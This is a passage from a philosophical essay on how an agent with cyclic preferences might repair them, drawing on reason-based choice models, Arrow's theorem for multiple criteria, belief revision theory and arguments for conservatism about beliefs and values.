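Their example is a choice among four cakes, each either sweet or not and either healthy or not. The weighing relation ranks being both sweet and healthy first, then only healthy, then only sweet, then neither.

| What motivates the agent | Resulting preferences |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet and healthy, then only healthy, then only sweet, then neither |
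| Health | The two healthy cakes tie for first, and the other two tie for last |
| Sweetness | The two sweet cakes tie for first, and the other two tie for last |
| Neither | All four tie |

A single weighing relation generates all four rankings. Dietrich and List prove that such a relation exists exactly when the agent's preferences satisfy two conditions. The first is that she is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. The second is that her preference between two options doesn't change when a property that neither has becomes motivating. The theorem assumes that if two motivational states are possible for her, so is the state containing only the properties they share. De Jongh and Liu's model is a special case in which all the relevant properties motivate the agent and the weighing relation is lexicographic.

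The job-seeker's cycle also fits this model if we again describe A as well paid and near, B as well paid and interesting, and C as interesting and near. When all three properties motivate her, her weighing relation must contain the cycle. Dietrich and List mostly assume that preferences are transitive and complete in every state, but they allow that the weighing relation may be neither, which can make the preferences intransitive or incomplete.

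Suppose that closeness stops motivating her, perhaps because she buys a car. B has both remaining properties, and A and C have one each. As long as she likes both properties, she ranks B first, and there is no cycle however she ranks A and C. Her weighing relation hasn't changed, so if she sells the car and closeness motivates her again, the cycle returns, as it did when the firm behind C renewed its offer. To remove the cycle permanently, she has to change how she weighs the three properties.

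The model doesn't explain how she could do this, because it treats the weighing relation as stable. This restriction matters in the cake example, where the agent doesn't prefer an unsweetened cake to an equally healthy sweet one in any of the four states. If sweetness stops motivating her, she becomes indifferent to it. But people also come to dislike sweet things, and a change in motivating properties can't produce that dislike here. A defender of the model could add the property of being cloying, but then the weighing relation must have ranked cloying cakes below others before she minded them.

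If the weighing relation can change, one again has to say how large a change is and how to choose between equally small ones. The weighing relation also has more to edit, since three properties have eight combinations and so 28 pairs of combinations, compared with three pairs of jobs. Dietrich and List add that the agent need not have direct access to her weighing relation, in which case she may be unable to edit it deliberately.

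A reason can also motivate her without being a good one. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), Dietrich and List distinguish motivating reasons from normative ones, which bear on what a person ought to prefer. The danger of reckless driving is a normative reason for a driver to give up his preference for it, even if danger doesn't motivate him. A repair that added this reason might improve his preferences, but the reason wouldn't come from the values he already has.

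### A small edit or a master criterion

It can also be hard to tell which reasons lie behind a preference. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, when the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. We would predict the same preference if we assumed that the colour of the cup motivated her. To find out which property matters, we would have to offer her coffee in a blue cup.

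The job-seeker's repairs have the same ambiguity. The three rankings she can reach by reversing one preference are also the rankings by pay, by interest and by closeness. If she ends up with the ranking by pay, we can't tell from her preferences among these jobs whether she made the smallest edit to her old values or decided that only pay matters.

A new job can show the difference between the two. Job E pays more than A, B and C but is duller and farther from home. She prefers A, B and C to E under her two-out-of-three rule.

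| Repair | Ranking | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse only C ≻ A | A, B, C, E | 1 |
| Put jobs that pay more than C first, and otherwise keep her preferences | A, B, E, C | 2 |
| Rank by pay | E, A, B, C | 4 |
| Rank by interest | B, C, A, E | 1 |
| Rank by closeness | C, A, B, E | 1 |

Ranking by pay reverses C ≻ A and her three preferences over E, so it is now a much larger change than the single edit. The radical upgrade in the second row lies in between. It gives pay some priority but still ranks A and B above E.

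In the table, the smallest edits have no such advantage over ranking by interest or closeness, because E is worst on both and either ranking still reverses only one preference. She needs two more jobs for the smallest edits to reverse fewer preferences than ranking by any of the three master criteria. Let F be more interesting than A, B and C but worse than them on pay and closeness, and let G be closer than them but worse on pay and interest. Ranking by any single criterion then reverses at least four preferences, while one or two reversals are enough to remove every cycle.

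These numbers depend on which jobs are on the list. If employer E offered ten start dates, ranking by pay would reverse 31 preferences, but the job-seeker's values would be the same. A defender of the master criterion could instead measure the change in the job-seeker's reasons. Ranking by pay deletes two criteria, however many jobs there are. The small edit deletes none, but it makes an exception to the rule that combines them.

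That exception is hard to justify if she considers only which job wins on each criterion. A beats C on pay but loses on interest and closeness, and E beats A in the same way. The small edit ranks A above C, which follows pay, but also ranks A above E, which goes against it. No weights for the criteria can support both choices, since pay would have to outweigh interest and closeness together in one case and not in the other. Ranking by pay at least treats the two comparisons alike.

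She can answer this by considering how large the differences are. Suppose she scores each job out of ten on each criterion.

| Job | Pay | Interest | Closeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 4 | 19 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| E | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each criterion ranks the jobs as before, and the totals put them in the order A, B, C, E. A pays far more than C and is only slightly duller and farther away, while E pays slightly more than A and is much worse on the other two criteria. She therefore has a reason to treat the two comparisons differently, and all three criteria still count equally.

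But she has changed her rule from counting wins to adding scores, and the result depends on the scores she chooses. If she gave B one more point for interest and one more for closeness, B would come first, and the new ranking would reverse two of her old preferences. The scores support the smallest edit only if she can defend them without appealing to the ranking they produce.

Without such a reason, the exception also causes trouble when similar jobs turn up. Suppose she has reversed C ≻ A and is then offered a job, C′, that is slightly worse than C in every respect but still beats A on interest and closeness. Her old rule puts C above C′ and C′ above A, which forms a new cycle with A ≻ C. The smallest repair is to reverse C′ ≻ A too. If she knew why she had ranked A above C, she could work out whether the same reason applied to C′.

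She can look for that reason without waiting for new offers by imagining a job like E, which is dull and distant but pays well, and asking whether she would take it over A. If she would, pay may well be her master criterion. If not, pay isn't her master criterion, and she needs another reason for ranking A above C.

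## Arrow's theorem and conflicting criteria

If the job-seeker finds no reason to rank A above C, she could look for a better rule than two-out-of-three for combining her criteria. A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits what any such rule can achieve. Arrow was writing about collective decisions, but each of her criteria ranks the jobs much as a voter ranks candidates.

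### May's experiment

The mathematician Kenneth May tested whether people's choices form cycles when their criteria conflict. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he had 62 college students choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, x, y and z.

| Trait | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Beauty | y | z | x |
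| Wealth | z | x | y |

The students compared two partners at a time and couldn't say they were indifferent. Seventeen of them, or 27%, chose x over y, y over z and z over x, as the two-out-of-three rule predicts. The other 45 made transitive choices.

The percentage alone is weak evidence, because students who tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles a quarter of the time. But only half of those cycles would run in this direction, or about eight students' worth. May found 17 students with this cycle and none with the opposite one.

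Some economists blamed the cycles on the lack of an option to express indifference. Others doubted that such cycles last. In 1957 the sociologist Arnold Rose reported asking 74 students to choose the more serious crime in every possible pair from a list of 13. When he repeated the test two months later, over 90% of the original cycles did not recur. Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined the data from more than 20 studies of people and animals and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. May's students may therefore not have had stable cyclic preferences, but carelessness doesn't explain why all their cycles ran in the same direction.

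### Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the five conditions in their modern form. Applied to the job-seeker's rule for combining criteria, they are:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result however the criteria rank the jobs. |
| Ordering | The result is always transitive and complete, though it may contain ties. |
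| Unanimity | If every criterion puts one job above another, so does the result. |
| Non-dictatorship | No single criterion prevails every time it puts one job above another. |
| Independence | Her overall preference between two jobs depends only on how each criterion ranks those two. |

(This independence condition is unrelated to the axiom about gambles with the same name.)

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. The two-out-of-three rule fails only the ordering condition, and ranking by pay alone fails only non-dictatorship.

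For three jobs and three criteria, a proof can start from her table. Pay ranks the jobs A, B, C; interest ranks them B, C, A; and closeness ranks them C, A, B. Suppose a rule meets every condition except perhaps non-dictatorship.

1. The result can't be a three-way tie. If it were, she could keep how each criterion ranks A against B and B against C, but let all three put A above C. By independence, A would still tie with B and B with C, so A would tie with C, which violates unanimity.
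2. One criterion must therefore prevail against the other two on some pair. Otherwise A would be at least as good as B, B as C, and C as A, and transitivity would make all three tie. Suppose pay prevails and puts A above C. By independence, it does so whenever it ranks A above C and the other two disagree.
3. Now let pay rank the jobs A, C, B, and let interest and closeness both put C first. Pay prevails on A and C, so A ≻ C. All three criteria put C above B, so C ≻ B, and by transitivity A ≻ B. Interest and closeness could have ranked A and B either way, so pay's ranking is enough to put A above B.
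4. Similar steps extend this to every other pair, which makes pay a dictator.

If interest or closeness had prevailed in the second step, it would have become the dictator instead.

### Whether the conditions fit one person

Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to a single decision-maker in 1986. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, they showed that no rule meeting four plausible conditions always combines a person's rankings by separate aspects into a transitive and complete overall ranking. A person can therefore have a coherent ranking for every aspect of a choice but an incoherent overall ranking. In the same year, Arrow and Hervé Raynaud explored what the theorem means for industrial decisions, work that Morreau lists among the early applications of the theorem to several criteria.

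Arrow's conditions don't require equal weights, so the theorem applies even if criteria, unlike voters, rarely deserve equal weight. Unequal weights don't necessarily help either. If the job-seeker counts pay twice, she gets A ≻ B and B ≻ C but a tie between A and C, which still violates transitivity. If she counts it three times, pay always prevails.

Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that Arrow's conditions don't suit a single person. *Plural identities and preference formation* (Binder, 2014) reports her objection as a conflict with supervenience, the principle that options can't differ in value unless they also differ in some non-evaluative respect. Voters can change their minds about a candidate who stays the same. But for job B to overtake job A on pay, at least one salary has to change, so the person is then comparing different jobs. That may be a reason to judge them differently, and it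 isn't clear why the person's verdicts in the two cases should match.

The job-seeker could answer that she wants a rule for future offers too, and treat A, B and C as labels for whatever jobs come up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Arrow's theorem advises against that reading because some later work in the field would not make sense under it. The reading also makes independence much more demanding, since the rule would have to treat two pairs of jobs alike whenever the criteria rank them in the same pattern. Versions of the theorem that use only one set of rankings make a similar assumption. The job-seeker has a reason to reject it, since A's pay exceeds C's by much more than job E's pay exceeds A's.

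Robert Nozick held that reasons don't come with weights, and that people assign the weights as they decide. If so, a person may have no fixed rule for Arrow's conditions to constrain. Assigning weights this way lets her settle any one choice, but weights that shift from one comparison to the next can produce a cycle.

### Why repair can't take pairs one at a time

Independence causes trouble for repair even without criteria. Suppose the job-seeker has a strict preference between every two jobs, and a repair rule meets three conditions:

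- It always returns a full strict ranking.
- It leaves her preferences unchanged if they already form such a ranking.
- Its result for each pair depends only on her preference between those two jobs.

No rule can meet all three. The rule must leave the coherent ranking A, B, C unchanged, so it keeps A ≻ B in that case. Its result for A and B depends only on her preference between those two, so it must keep A ≻ B whatever her other preferences are. For the same reason, it must keep B ≻ C, which occurs in the same ranking, and C ≻ A, which occurs in the ranking C, A, B. Given her cycle, the rule therefore returns it unchanged.

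Allowing ties or gaps in the result doesn't help, because the rule still has to keep every preference she started with. Taking into account how firmly she holds each preference doesn't help either, provided that a preference of any firmness can occur in a coherent ranking. Giving up the least firm preference breaks the cycle, but finding it requires comparing all three preferences. A rule that altered coherent preferences would hardly count as repair, so any rule that works must make the verdict on A and B depend on other options.

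Repair by the fewest reversals does this. Suppose she keeps her cycle but also compares D with the other jobs in one of two ways.

| Where she places D | Smallest repair | Preference reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Below B and C, above A | B, C, D, A | A ≻ B |
| Below A and B, above C | A, B, D, C | C ≻ A |

Each case has only one smallest repair, because exactly one preference appears in all her cycles. Her preferences among A, B and C are the same in both rows, but her preferences involving D determine whether A or B ends up higher.

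Arrow's two arguments for independence do not show that this is a defect, because they concern unavailable options, whereas D is a real offer and the job-seeker knows what she thinks of it. Arrow first argued that if a candidate dies after the vote, the choice among the survivors should not depend on how people ranked the dead candidate. But nobody's preferences change in this example, and the independence condition compares cases in which some preferences differ. Arrow later added that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options.

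The political scientist Gerry Mackie objects that the condition also excludes options that plainly are relevant. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would make the collective ranking of Bush and Gore independent of what voters thought of Nader, who was on the ballot. D is relevant in a similar way, because it shows which preference conflicts with the most others. But its influence is limited, because two jobs that end up next to each other in a smallest repair always keep their original order. Otherwise, swapping them would undo one reversal without affecting any other pair.

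Manipulation is a more serious worry. Iain McLean defends independence for elections because voting methods without it are easy to manipulate. In the job-seeker's case, the firm offering B could advertise a decoy job that she would place where D is in the first row. The decoy would make B the only job that could come first after a smallest repair, when previously any of three jobs, including B, could. She has reason to let D affect her ranking if it is a job she might take, but not if a firm invented it to steer her.

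### Ways around the theorem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most theorists have moved beyond negative readings of Arrow's theorem and now study the trade-offs between its conditions. Arrow allowed only rankings as inputs because it seemed meaningless to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen extended the framework to include strengths of preference and comparisons between people. The job-seeker likewise compared strengths across criteria when she scored the jobs out of ten. Adding up scores always gives a transitive ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator. It also lets her compare A with B without considering C. But it assumes that a point for pay is worth as much as a point for interest.

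*Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner 2018) describes a debate among philosophers of science about whether such comparisons are possible when choosing between theories by criteria such as accuracy and simplicity. Samir Okasha follows Sen in allowing them and gives the example of Bayesian inference, which multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability of the evidence given the theory. Jacob Stegenga replies that in most interesting cases, scientists have only rankings that they can't compare across criteria. Gaertner and Nicolas Wüthrich propose grading theories on a common verbal scale. The job-seeker could do the same if she can call A's pay excellent and its location acceptable.

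Another way out is to show that the troublesome conflicts won't arise. Suppose the options lie on a line, such as temperature, and each criterion has an ideal point and ranks options lower the farther they are from it in either direction. Such rankings are called single-peaked, and Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority rule over an odd number of them always produces a transitive result. The job-seeker's criteria don't fit this pattern, because each of her three jobs comes last on one criterion, and the middle of three options on a line can never come last in a single-peaked ranking.

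Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson argue that engineering requirements are commonly single-peaked, since engineers want less of something, more of it, or a particular amount. Gaertner responds with four designs, a, b, c and d, in order of increasing power.

| Criterion | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Weight | a, b, c, d |
| Power relative to weight | c, b, d, a |
| Cost | d, a, b, c |

Each ranking makes sense on its own, but a, b and d form the same pattern as the job-seeker's three jobs. In any case, restricting future conflicts does not remove a cycle she already has.

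The job-seeker could also accept an incomplete result. Allan Gibbard studied rules that guarantee transitive strict preferences but not transitive indifference, and that meet Arrow's other conditions apart from non-dictatorship. Each of these rules has an "oligarchy", here a group of criteria. The rule adopts any preference the whole group shares, and each member can veto a preference opposite to its own. If pay and interest form the group, she keeps only B ≻ C, as when she deleted closeness. If all three criteria belong to it, she keeps no preferences.

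Binder allows the criteria to have gaps as well, and finds that two criteria are then enough to produce a cycle. Suppose pay ranks only A above B and C above D for the job-seeker, while interest ranks only B above C and D above A. If she ranks each pair by whichever criterion covers it, she gets A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A. The criteria never conflict on any pair, so the cycle doesn't depend on one criterion outvoting another.

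Binder avoids such cycles by restricting the criteria. For any three options, if one criterion puts x above y and one puts y above z, then some criterion must put x above z. An agent can then prefer x to y whenever at least one criterion favours x and none favours y. These preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent prefers x to y and y to z. By the restriction, some criterion puts x above z. If another put z above x, then some criterion would also have to put z above y, and the agent wouldn't have preferred y to z. The job-seeker's original three criteria satisfy the restriction, but they disagree about every pair, so this rule leaves her with three gaps.

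The remaining option within Arrow's framework is to let one criterion dominate, perhaps with others to break ties. Defenders of a single overriding goal can cite the theorem, because only a dominant criterion satisfies the other four conditions. Marcel Weber accepts a dominant criterion for scientific theories and suggests fruitfulness. Scott and Antonsson consider dominance irrational in engineering, where even a manager with sole authority weighs several criteria. If pay dominates, the job-seeker has to accept job E, however dull and distant it is. She can avoid this by giving up independence, which she has to do anyway if she wants a repair rule that leaves coherent preferences unchanged.

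The Kemeny rule gives up independence and keeps all the criteria. It selects the ranking with the smallest total distance from the criteria's rankings, using the measure that Kemeny and Snell derived from their axioms. The ranking A, B, C reverses no pairs in the ranking by pay and two pairs in each of the others, for a total of four. The rankings by interest and by closeness also total four, and the remaining three possible rankings total five. The rule therefore produces the same three-way tie as before.

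In 1978 H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that among rules that count every criterion equally and may return several tied rankings, only the Kemeny rule satisfies three conditions:

- Neutrality: renaming the options makes no difference.
- Consistency: if two separate groups of criteria select some of the same rankings, the combined group selects exactly the rankings they share.
- Condorcet condition: if most criteria put x above y, no selected ranking puts y immediately above x. If the criteria split evenly and a selected ranking has x and y as neighbours, swapping them gives another selected ranking.

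Consistency is an attractive requirement when the criteria belong to one person. If the job-seeker's financial criteria give a single ranking, and her personal criteria give the same one, it would be odd for all the criteria together to give a different ranking.

Slater's method reverses the fewest of her overall preferences. It can select different rankings from the Kemeny rule because it ignores how many criteria support each preference. Since it still satisfies neutrality and the Condorcet condition, the theorem implies that it violates consistency. If she knows which criteria produced her cycle of preferences, this is a reason to measure a repair's distance from the criteria's rankings instead of from the cycle.

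### Doyle's argument against a universal method

The same theorem applies to belief revision. The AGM approach relies on an entrenchment ranking, which needs some basis. Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, points out that people have many reasons for keeping one belief over another, such as its being more specific, more recent, more probable or from a better source. These criteria often don't apply, and they can conflict. For example, someone may expect Quakers to be pacifists and Republicans not to be. Richard Nixon was both, and neither category is more specific than the other, so specificity can't determine which expectation to keep.

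Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman proved a version of Arrow's theorem for criteria that may leave some options uncompared. They added a condition called conflict resolution, which requires the overall result to compare two options whenever at least one criterion does. No method of combining criteria meets both this condition and their versions of Arrow's conditions. Doyle concludes that a universal method of rational belief revision is unlikely, and that the only general way to get a complete ranking is to build it by hand.

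One could choose which beliefs to give up by ranking them from least to most valuable, but such rankings are inflexible. Suppose an agent has 1,001 beliefs of nearly equal value and has to give up either the most valuable one or all the others. A method that protects the highest-ranked belief makes her give up the other thousand. Counting or weighing the beliefs would avoid this, but no strict ranking of individual beliefs can express such a method.

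Arrow's theorem excludes only methods that meet all of its conditions, so a general method could still violate independence. Doyle warns that the results would then be erratic. For example, an agent who has to give up the conjunction of x and y might keep y, but if she also has to give up an unrelated belief z, she might keep x instead. The objection is fair when z is unrelated to x and y, but weaker when the other options belong to the same conflict, as D does for the job-seeker.

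Doyle also asks whether the theorem would still hold if the criteria shared some structure, for instance if each favoured believing more over believing less. Such structure might help with beliefs, since it is usually better to know more. The job-seeker's criteria share no such structure, because she can infer little from a job's pay about how interesting it is or how far she would have to travel.

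## Why prefer the smallest change

The job-seeker can find the smallest repairs of her cycle by applying a repair rule to all her preferences together. She still needs a reason to prefer those repairs to a larger change, such as ranking every job by pay. Philosophers have argued about similar questions, such as whether to keep existing beliefs or existing things of value.

### Conservatism about beliefs

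In 1951 W. V. Quine held that when experience contradicts our theories, the new system of beliefs should fit the experience, be simple and disturb the old system as little as possible, a requirement known as minimum mutilation. Gilbert Harman adopted a similar principle in *Change in View* (1986). According to Feldman's review (1989), Harman measures a change by counting the explicit beliefs a person adds or drops. In *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View*, Harman, Bienkowski and colleagues (1987) balance the amount of change against the gain in explanatory coherence. They disagree among themselves about whether counting is likely to work or whether some beliefs need more weight than others.

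Harman also held that a person may go on believing something until she has a special reason to stop. People forget why they came to believe most things, so they would have few beliefs left if they had to give up every one whose grounds they had forgotten. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, points out that "conservatism" can mean either Harman's principle or the principle of making no larger change than necessary. Someone can accept the second principle without accepting the first.

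A bolder version of conservatism is that merely holding a belief gives it some justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* recounts David Christensen's objection that if a coin lands out of sight and someone simply decides to believe it landed tails, she has no justification for her belief. She may reasonably keep believing that India has more people than the United States, even though she has forgotten where she learned it. But Christensen thinks her background beliefs justify this, for instance that she got the information from a reliable source and that nobody has ever contradicted her.

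Hamid Vahid replies that the coin is not a case of forgotten evidence, because the believer never had any. This reply protects Harman's principle about persistence but not the bolder claim. Ted Poston limits the bolder claim to cases with no evidence either way. The believer could then say, "It landed tails, but I have no evidence that it did", which sounds absurd.

McCain (2008), in *The virtues of epistemic conservatism*, defends a version with two exceptions. A person loses her justification for a belief if she has better reasons for its denial, or if her reasons are equally good on both sides and the denial fits her other beliefs at least as well. The second exception covers the coin, because heads and tails fit her other beliefs equally well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that evidence and coherence then provide most of the justification, and the mere fact of believing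 provides very little.

Christensen's objection has less force when applied to preferences, at least for a Humean, because someone who simply likes claret more than hock isn't making a mistake. Her preference gives her a reason to drink claret, but it doesn't obviously give her a reason to keep that preference, and a defence of small changes to preferences requires such a reason.

### Whether belief revision minimises change

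A defender of small changes might appeal to the success of AGM. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, still presents minimal change as one of AGM's central ideas. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott argues that logicians who say this, including his earlier self, have misdescribed their own theories.

Suppose an agent believes that the bird in the trap is white and comes from Sweden, then learns that it isn't white. She could keep her belief about Sweden or forget everything except what she has just learned. Forgetting everything loses the belief about Sweden, but keeping it gives her a new belief, that the bird is a non-white bird from Sweden. Neither set of changes contains the other, even though keeping the belief looks like the smaller change. Rott proves that the same is true of any two different revisions that contradict the old beliefs, provided that each is consistent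 and contains all its own consequences. If one change counts as smaller than another only when the other contains it, every such revision is minimal, including forgetting everything except the new information.

He also argues against the idea that AGM always gives up the least entrenched belief. His formal counterexample fits a host who is fairly sure that Pat isn't coming to a party and less sure that Quinn is. She is surest of all that if Pat comes, Quinn will too. She also believes that if Quinn comes, Pat won't, but only because she doesn't expect Pat. Then Pat accepts the invitation. Her belief that Quinn is coming and her belief that if Quinn comes, Pat won't, together conflict with the news. Pat's coming gives her a new reason to expect Quinn, so she sensibly drops the second belief, and AGM permits this even though that belief was more entrenched.

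One defence of minimal change measures changes in the agent's entrenchment ranking instead of her beliefs. Rott replies with an example from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. An agent who knows nothing about Fred learns that he is a bird, then that he is red, and then that he isn't a bird. If she changes her ranking as little as possible each time, she ends up with no view about whether Fred is red, because she had accepted that he was red only for the case in which he is a bird. Rott claims only that AGM's success is no evidence for conservatism. He doesn't conclude that people should stop being conservative.

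His first result depends on compound beliefs such as "not white and from Sweden", but a set of ordered pairs contains no compounds. The diner's complete reversal includes every change in each of her two smaller revisions, so it is larger. The problem returns only if we also count every "and" and "or" sentence about her preferences.

Schulte (2002), in *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence*, makes the disagreement more precise by separating losses from additions. A revision is Pareto-minimal if no other revision that accepts the new information makes fewer changes of one kind without making new changes of the other. A stricter principle gives absolute priority to avoiding losses.

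| Principle | If the news is new but fits the old beliefs | If the news contradicts the old beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-minimal change | Anything from keeping all the old beliefs to keeping none, with no additions beyond what the news and old beliefs imply | Any set of beliefs that includes the news |
| No avoidable losses | Keep all the old beliefs | Accept a contradiction or, if that is forbidden, have an opinion about everything |
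| AGM | Keep all the old beliefs and add only the news and what follows | Any consistent set that includes the news, subject to rules linking different revisions |

An agent who gives up as few beliefs as possible ends up with opinions about everything because of how logic treats conditionals. In Schulte's example, an agent believes that two objects are on a table and has no view about a third. Since she believes the first object is there, she is committed to both "if the first isn't there, the third is" and "if the first isn't there, the third isn't", because logicians count a conditional as true when its first part is false. When she learns that the first object isn't there, she can consistently keep only one of these conditionals. If she gives up no more than she must, she keeps one and so forms an opinion about the third object.

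The job-seeker gets an equally odd result if she insists on transitivity and keeps every judgement that one job is at least as good as another. Her cycle contains three such judgements, and she can keep them all only by judging the jobs equally good. By this standard she has lost nothing, yet all three of her strict preferences are gone. "Change as little as possible" can therefore mean several different things, and an argument for small changes has to support the right one.

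### Three reasons to keep preferences

Grüne-Yanoff's principle of preference conservatism says that if an agent prefers A to B, and this is consistent with her other preferences, she is justified in keeping the preference until something defeats it. A defeater is a reason against holding the preference that is at least as good as her reasons for holding it, provided she can consistently drop the preference. He concludes that she should not change her preferences unnecessarily.

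Each preference in the job-seeker's cycle is inconsistent with the other two taken together, so the principle doesn't yet protect any of the three. It protects her unrelated preference for tea over coffee, and once she has dropped C ≻ A, it also protects A ≻ B and B ≻ C. But it doesn't determine which of the three she should drop first. It also permits her to keep her preferences without requiring it, so Grüne-Yanoff offers three further arguments for not changing them unnecessarily.

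One reason to prefer the smallest change is that revision takes effort. An agent has to work out what to change and then change it, which can be hard with appetites or addictions. But a larger change is often easier to work out. Finding the smallest repair of a long list is NP-hard, whereas ranking the same list by pay only requires sorting it. The effort of giving up preferences also depends on which ones they are. A smoker would find it easier to give up twenty mild preferences about breakfast than one preference for cigarettes. This argument therefore supports the repair that takes the least effort, which may not be the smallest.

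His second argument is that preferences store the results of past reasoning. Someone who has forgotten why she avoids a certain employer may still do well to avoid it, provided that, as in the example of India's population, she has some reason to trust the process that produced the preference. The job-seeker has a reason to keep A ≻ B if she compared A and B carefully last spring, but there may be little reasoning to preserve in C ≻ A if it came from a week of cancelled trains.

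The last argument is that preferences are part of who a person is, and that she can't carry out a long plan if she keeps changing her mind about its goal. This is a good reason for stability, but it doesn't always favour the fewest edits. If the job-seeker has already rented a flat near job C, reversing C ≻ A may upset her plans more than reversing several preferences about jobs she doesn't intend to take. One large change announced a year ahead may also be easier to plan around than a small change every week.

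### If changes were cheap and records complete

Some of these arguments depend on human limitations. If an agent could edit her preferences at will and had a complete record of why she acquired each one, giving up a preference would take no effort, though she would still have to work out which one to give up.

The argument from stored reasoning would mostly disappear too, because she could consult the reasoning itself. McGrath, in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, traces much of the appeal of conservatism about beliefs to its account of memory, and she wouldn't need to rely on memory in the same way. Gärdenfors argues that keeping track of the sources of beliefs takes far more work than it is worth. Doyle answers with the example of reason maintenance systems, AI programs that record a reason for each conclusion they draw. Each reason lists the beliefs that must be present and those that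 must be absent for the conclusion to hold. If no reason depends on the absence of a belief, update time grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. Doyle argues that an entrenchment ranking containing the same information would take at least as much work to maintain.

These programs drop a belief when its last reason fails, however long they have held it. They are still conservative when the same reasons support more than one set of beliefs, for example if a program should believe X unless it believes Y, and Y unless it believes X. Doyle designed his original program to choose a set close to its previous one. An agent with full records of her reasons could likewise use minimal change to choose among results that those reasons support equally well. Even full records can still leave more than one such result. The job-seeker already knows exactly why she holds each preference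 in her cycle, and each still has two criteria for it and one against.

The argument from planning still holds, and it may be stronger when goals are easy to edit. An agent who can change her goals in a moment is hard for other people and her own earlier self to rely on. The argument from identity still holds if she values being the same sort of person over time.

Easy editing also weakens the case for small changes, but only if the job-seeker would want to reverse a mistake. She may be able to restore any deleted preference from her records, but after deciding that only pay counts, she would see no point in caring about interesting work again. If she had dropped only C ≻ A, she would still have the values she needs to regret it. This is a reason to avoid changes that remove the standards she would use to judge them. It usually favours small edits over adopting a single goal, but it doesn't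 favour the very smallest edit.

### Valued things and the valuing of them

In *Rescuing Conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards existing things of value. He thought it wrong to destroy a valuable thing merely because something slightly more valuable could take its place, though a large enough improvement could justify the loss. On this view, someone who demolishes a fine old library to build a slightly better one has overlooked a reason to keep the old one.

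Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that conservatism about value can make it rational to prefer the status quo. On this view, the fact that a valuable thing already exists gives people a reason to prefer it, which they wouldn't have if it didn't exist. Nebel doesn't claim that being the status quo is itself a reason. His opening example is New Coke, which beat the original in blind tests in 1985 but failed because people objected to losing the old drink.

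Cohen's argument does not apply directly to the job-seeker's values, because keeping a valued thing is different from keeping one's valuing of it. If the library's admirer loses interest in architecture, the library still stands and is no less fine. Conversely, someone who prizes novelty above all can keep that value for life while constantly replacing everything she owns. The argument gives her a reason to stop replacing things, and so perhaps to change her values.

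A reason to preserve a valuable thing is also a reason to keep valuing it when the valuing is part of the thing. A friendship ends when the friends stop caring about each other, so a friend who has a reason to preserve it has a reason to go on caring. A lifelong commitment to a craft may be similar. But it's hard to see what of value the job-seeker would destroy by dropping her preference for C over A. At most, value conservatism supports protecting values that help make up something worth having, and on that view the size of the loss depends on how much the lost values are worth, not how many there are.

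### The reversal test

*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, objects that such conservatism turns a known psychological bias, status quo bias, into a theory. Bostrom and Ord (2006) review the evidence for this bias in *The Reversal Test*. In one experiment, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had, although roughly half should have preferred the other gift. Attachment to the gift might explain this, but it is less likely to explain the results of a survey of Californian electricity customers. Among those with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

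Bostrom and Ord test for the bias by asking people who oppose a change whether they would welcome the opposite change. Their main example is raising human intelligence. Most people who oppose it would also oppose lowering intelligence, so they need to explain why the present level is best. If they can't, they have reason to suspect their judgement.

Nebel extends the test to preferences in general and lists answers that pass it: switching may be costly, the alternative may be uncertain, or deliberating may take more effort than it is worth. Grüne-Yanoff's arguments from cost, planning and stored reasoning are similar. An appeal to identity alone is weaker, because critics of status quo bias don't accept that something is better just because it exists or has lasted a long time. Value conservatives reply that the existence of a valuable thing does matter. The test can't settle that dispute,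 because the two sides disagree about which answers should pass.

The test is harder to apply to values than to intelligence. Suppose the job-seeker now gives pay a third of the weight in her decisions and wants neither more nor less. When asked why a third is best, she can say that any other weight would lead her to take jobs she now considers worse. But if she gave pay nine-tenths of the weight, she could give the same answer. A person's present values nearly always pass the test if she also uses them to judge the alternatives. To make the test informative, she needs another standard, such as a preference about what sort of person to be.

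Nebel argues that subjective theories, which base reasons on an agent's own preferences, can't plausibly condemn status quo bias. Full information wouldn't always remove the bias, and requiring agents to ignore which option is the status quo would just assume that the bias is irrational. A subjectivist therefore has little ground for calling the job-seeker irrational if she wants to keep her present values, but also has no objection to someone who prefers a fresh start.

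### When a small change is the wrong one

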